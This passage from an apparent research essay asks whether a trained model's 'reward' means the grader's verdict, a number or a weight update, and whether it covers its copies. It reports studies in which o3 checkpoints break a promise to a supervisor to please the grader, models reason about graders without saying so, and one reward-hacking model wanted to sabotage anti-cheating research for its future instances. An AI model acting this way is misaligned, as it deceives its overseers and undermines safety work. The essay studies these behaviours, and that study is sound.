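They also found a similarly small set of "dopamine neurons", which follow changes in the chance of success. To measure these changes, they had the model finish a solution many times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it got the right answer. One such neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake, as an error signal should, rather than an estimate of reward. But they measured success by correct answers, so the level question remains open. To separate success from the grader's verdict, we would need problems for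 which the model knows that the grader marks the correct answer wrong.

The probes are even less informative about copies. Two copies have the same value neurons in the same places, so finding those neurons gives us information about the type the copies share, but not about either copy's tokens of it. The probes predicted each run's success at the problem it was working on. We would need a different experiment to learn whether the same neurons would respond to news about another copy's chances.

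### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied behaviour, using a design that separates the grader's wishes from the developer's. They had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents about an imaginary world, then trained the model under study on them so that it would believe them. The documents described what graders and developers want but never showed an AI acting on those wishes, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

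Teaching a model only what the grader wants would give an ambiguous result. If a model starts using a certain style of code after learning that the grader likes it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like the style too. The researchers saw models draw this kind of conclusion about users in early trials, so they trained two copies of each model on opposite worlds. In the completion world, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the honesty world, these preferences are swapped.

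Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. The models were early and late checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which they broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Completion world | Honesty world | Gap |
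|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Moving from the honesty world to the completion world multiplies the odds of a broken promise by nearly 70 for the late checkpoint and roughly doubles them for the early one. In one transcript from the late checkpoint, the model recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasons that the grader only runs tests, and breaks its promise.

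A rough model shows what the gap measures. Let g be how strongly the model follows what it believes the grader wants, and d how strongly it follows what it believes the developer wants. In the completion world, the push towards breaking the promise is g − d, and in the honesty world it is d − g. The difference is

(g − d) − (d − g) = 2(g − d)

Anything that affects both copies equally cancels out when the two are compared. This matters because the documents seem to have made honesty more prominent in general. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either kind of training than before.

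The researchers also used harmless features of code, such as single or double quotation marks, to compare the influence of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. During the o3 run, the grader gained influence against each of the other three, while the balance among those three changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints had therefore not just become more responsive to authorities in general. In another test, training an open-weight model to cheat on coding tasks raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

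This is the most direct evidence so far on the level question. The late checkpoint's choices follow the grader even when it believes that its developers want something else, so success as the developers would define it isn't the only thing guiding those choices. But a statement in the documents that the grader rewards a behaviour implies a favourable verdict, a high number and a change to the weights together, and the experiment can't separate these.

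The copy question gets no such help. Suppose a model cares both about what its own grader thinks and about what the graders of other instances think, with strengths g_own and g_others. The documents describe one kind of grader with the same tastes everywhere, so both terms always push the same way, and the gap becomes

2(g_own + g_others − d)

A model that pursues only its own instance's reward can therefore produce the same gap as one that pursues every instance's reward. Telling these models apart would require two instances whose graders reward different behavior.

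The method also assumes that "the grader" in the documents connects with whatever concept the model uses when it acts. Højmark and colleagues argue that any capable model has good reason to represent its grader, and so treat the grader as a natural abstraction, but they list a possible mismatch as a limitation. If the concepts hadn't connected at all, the gap should have been near zero even for a model that cared a great deal about reward, so the 78-point gap suggests that they did connect in the late checkpoint. The other limitations include the use of a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the chance that more capable models will notice that someone has inserted a belief.

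### Representations of graders inside Claude

A model can represent its grader internally without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues summarise what Anthropic reported in 2026 about the internal states of its Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the prompts nor the model's output mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally represented environments that were easier to cheat in differently from those that were harder. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward.

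That last result is better evidence of a reward concept than the value neurons are. The researchers identified the state by its connection with graders, whereas Xu and colleagues looked for anything that predicted correct answers. The state also appears to help the model earn reward. On Millikan's theory, an effect of this kind gives a state its function if the state persisted in training because of that effect.

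The representations of how easy it is to cheat are also weak evidence on the copy question. They vary with the running instance's environment. If they are part of the model's reward concept, this variation fits a concept of this instance's reward better than a concept tied permanently to one early grader, like the sorter's register A. But a concept of all instances' rewards could also use information about the local environment, because an instance can usually affect only its own score. A probe applied to one episode at a time can't show whether the model would care about another episode's score if it could change that score.

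Alexander Meinke, who supervised the work on opposite beliefs, has said in online comments that his notion of a reward-seeker deliberately leaves open the level at which the model thinks about reward. The model might reason about what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or what number a particular memory location holds.

The level at which an AI's "reward" is defined can matter in practice. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses giving AIs some of what they want when this is easy to do. If an AI wants a grader to give it a high score, developers can supply the score without changing any deployed weights. If it wants an actual weight update, they could still satisfy it fairly easily by updating a spare copy, as long as it doesn't mind whether the updated weights are the ones used for important work. But this might not satisfy an AI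 that wants an update to *its* weights, if it doesn't count the spare copy's weights as its own.

### Copies that play against each other

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Each copy is therefore deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, much as the sorter's instances decided whether to keep the fast camera or give it away.

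Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's, and defecting earns a copy one more point whatever the other copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because a copy that cooperates has evidence that the other is cooperating too.

In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. For each version they sampled 16 responses at every step and graded each response by the points it would earn on average against the other 15. They then reinforced each response according to how far its grade was above or below the average of the 16.

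If 8 of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its grade is 16/15, or about 1.07. Defectors score above the average of 0.5, so training makes defecting more likely. As with the camera, crediting each response with both players' points would reverse this, since cooperators would score 1.47 and defectors 0.53.

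After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say, when asked directly, that causal decision theory is correct. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Kimi said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. The researchers caution that they chose a very simple environment so that the effect could be observed with few resources, and that the pressure in ordinary training with several agents may be much weaker.

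So a rule about which instance gets the credit can change how a model reasons about its copies, even in abstract discussion. This doesn't show that training changed whose points the model means by "my points", because the prompts already state whose points are whose. In one game, two market stalls set their prices, and the prompt specifies what "you" get and what "they" get. In a response from the first step, Kimi decides to cooperate because it expects to get 1 point for itself instead of 0. It could have cared about the same points throughout and changed its mind only about how to get them.

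Cooperation therefore isn't a sign that a model's concept of "my reward" covers both copies' rewards. A one-way gift would be a more informative test, for example one where the first copy can give up 1 point so that the second gets 2, and the second has no decision to make.

| The model cares about | Decision theory | Twin prisoner's dilemma | One-way gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own instance's points | Causal | Defects | Keeps |
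| Its own instance's points | Evidential | Cooperates | Keeps |
| Both instances' points | Either | Cooperates | Gives |

Even a copy that cares only about its own points might give to another copy if it follows updateless decision theory. Under that theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its own situation, when it could just as easily have turned out to be the one receiving. Kimi's answers before and after training suggest that this isn't far-fetched, since the theories it favored besides causal decision theory were mostly updateless decision theory and similar ones.

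### Goals that cover other instances

Meinke has also discussed whether trained models' goals are indexical. He was replying to someone who expected them to be, partly because training with several agents would force a model to separate its own interests from those of others. Meinke finds this plausible but points out that other training pushes in the opposite direction. A model has an incentive to identify with its other instances if it is trained to send out sub-agents that are instances of itself, or to continue a long task from a summary of its earlier work after its context window fills up. He expects that developers currently do much more of this kind of training than of training in which agents compete.

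The other reason started from what models learn before reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the idea that a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. Meinke replies that the same starting point could favour goals about something in the real world rather than about the current episode.

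Meinke cites a model that had learned to cheat for reward during training. By his account, it came to value reward highly and wanted to sabotage research on preventing such cheating, so that future instances of itself could get reward easily. An instance that cared only about reward in its own episode would have gained nothing from that sabotage. Meinke concludes that the model valued reward in an at least partly non-indexical way, though he calls the evidence mild.

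The sabotage is evidence against the narrowest meanings of "my reward", but it fits several broader ones. The model might have valued reward for anyone, in which case it should have been just as willing to help another company's models. Or its concept might still have been indexical, but referred to the reward of a thinker that extends beyond a single episode. If that thinker is the model as a whole, "my reward" includes what its future instances receive, so even an entirely selfish model would have the same reason to sabotage the research. The thinker then can't be one exact set of weights, because further training may change the weights that future instances run on.

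The model's stated reason may also not have caused the sabotage. Training on cheating could have made the model more willing to behave badly in general, and concern for future instances could have been an explanation that suited the situation. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by comparing how often the model commits sabotage that would make reward easier to get for a later version of itself, for an unrelated model, or for no one.

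### What models say they are

We could also ask models how far they think "I" extends. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* extends an experiment from *The Artificial Self*. Each trial began with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model what it was. One prompt identified it with its weights, another with the current conversation, and others with a character, a collective or a lineage of successive versions. The model then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of several identities, including its current one. Half of the non-minimal identity prompts contained deliberate contradictions.

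Across 4,200 trials with five models, every coherent identity got a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But models were much more tolerant of contradictions in their assigned identity. In 36 of 48 combinations of assigned identity and alternatives, a contradictory assigned identity got the highest average rating, and in the other 12 it came second. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this effect. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions, but it sometimes explained them away when they were in its own prompt, for instance by interpreting them as honest uncertainty.

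The ratings are about identity, not reward, but they show how much the way a model describes itself can depend on a few sentences of text. Two instances with the same weights might give opposite answers to the question "does your reward include what other instances receive?" because their prompts differ. The prompt might change only what the model says, or it might also change which thinker the instance takes itself to be, and therefore what "my reward" refers to in that conversation. To decide between these explanations, we would have to test whether the assigned identity also affects the model's choices about reward and the internal states behind them.

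### An experiment with two copies

Gorbachev wrote in *Compound Agents Agenda* (November 2026) that it is far from clear what an AI agent's "self" consists of, and that there have been few experiments on the subject. Researchers could combine the existing methods to study the copy question directly, by varying which copy gets the reward while holding everything else fixed.

The experiment would start with a model that already acts on beliefs about its grader, such as the late o3 checkpoint. Grader 1 scores its work on a series of tasks. Researchers then make a copy with the same weights and transcript, so both instances have a record of grader 1's scores. From then on, grader 1 scores only instance 1 and grader 2 scores only instance 2. Before the next task, a message tells each instance which one it is and which grader will be switched on. These two facts vary independently, giving four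 conditions, and the rest of the text is identical.

First, the researchers would look for an internal state that rises when the model expects reward. They would include tasks for which the model knows that the grader rewards wrong answers, to avoid finding a state that only predicts whether an answer is correct. They would then measure this state in all four conditions. The last three columns of the table show the results we would expect for each of three things the state might represent.

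| The instance is | Active grader | Own reward | Grader 1's reward | Reward of both instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | High | High | High |
| 1 | 2 | Low | Low | High |
| 2 | 1 | Low | High | High |
| 2 | 2 | High | Low | High |

The results for instance 1 can't distinguish its own reward from grader 1's reward, just as nothing in the original sorter's history could. The copy's results can. If e is +1 for instance 1 and −1 for instance 2, and w is +1 when grader 1 is active and −1 when grader 2 is, the researchers can fit

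state = c + αw + βew

A concept of grader 1's reward would give a positive α, and a concept of the instance's own reward a positive β. If the concept covers both instances, α and β should both be near zero. They would also be near zero if the state had nothing to do with reward, so the researchers also need a condition in which neither grader is active. In that condition, a state that stands for the reward of both instances should fall.

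The behavioural part would test whether one instance helps another when it gets nothing in return. When only grader 2 is active, instance 1 could spend time improving instance 2's work and leave its own task unfinished. If it helps, it may be treating instance 2's reward as its own, or it may just be helpful, so in some runs the recipient should be an unrelated model. With 300 runs per condition, about as many as Højmark and colleagues used in the promise test, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a 20-point difference between recipients would be easy to detect.

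The researchers could connect the two parts by copying the state from a run in which the instance expected a reward into a run in which it expected none. If the instance then worked as though grader 2 were about to score it, that would mean the state was guiding its choices.

A model might recognise all this as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. The method of opposite beliefs would help here. One set of documents could describe grader 1 as preferring single quotation marks and grader 2 as preferring double ones, and another set could reverse this. In the earlier notation, the gap for each instance would then be

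2(g_own − g_others)

which is positive if the instance cares more about its own grader and near zero if it cares equally about both.

To answer the level question, the researchers would keep one instance and separate the candidates one at a time. They could tell the instance that the grader will approve its work but a bug will record a 0, or that the system will record a 1 but make no update. If the state stays high after the bug warning and the instance works as hard as before, the state is more likely to be tracking the verdict than the recorded number.

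Kaplan's rule, a relational function and a description that starts from the particular thought all predict a strongly positive β, so that result wouldn't distinguish between them. But all three give the same referent, so the result would still answer the copy question for that model in that setting. A supporter of the causal theory could reply that the message gave instance 2 a new concept, and that before reading it the instance was still thinking about grader 1. Examining instance 2's state before the message wouldn't refute this, because at that point the two instances have had exactly the same input and are in the same state.

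The results might also depend on the wording. If β were positive when the message said "you are instance 2" and near zero when it said "you are running as instance 2 of this model", one could argue, as with Sider's example of exchanged bodies, that the concept is indeterminate. To support that argument, the researchers would have to try many wordings and show that no single content explained the whole pattern.

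The experiment measures only thoughts that occur after copying. Even if it showed that both copies have definite concepts of their own rewards, we couldn't infer what the original's single estimate of its future reward referred to before the split.
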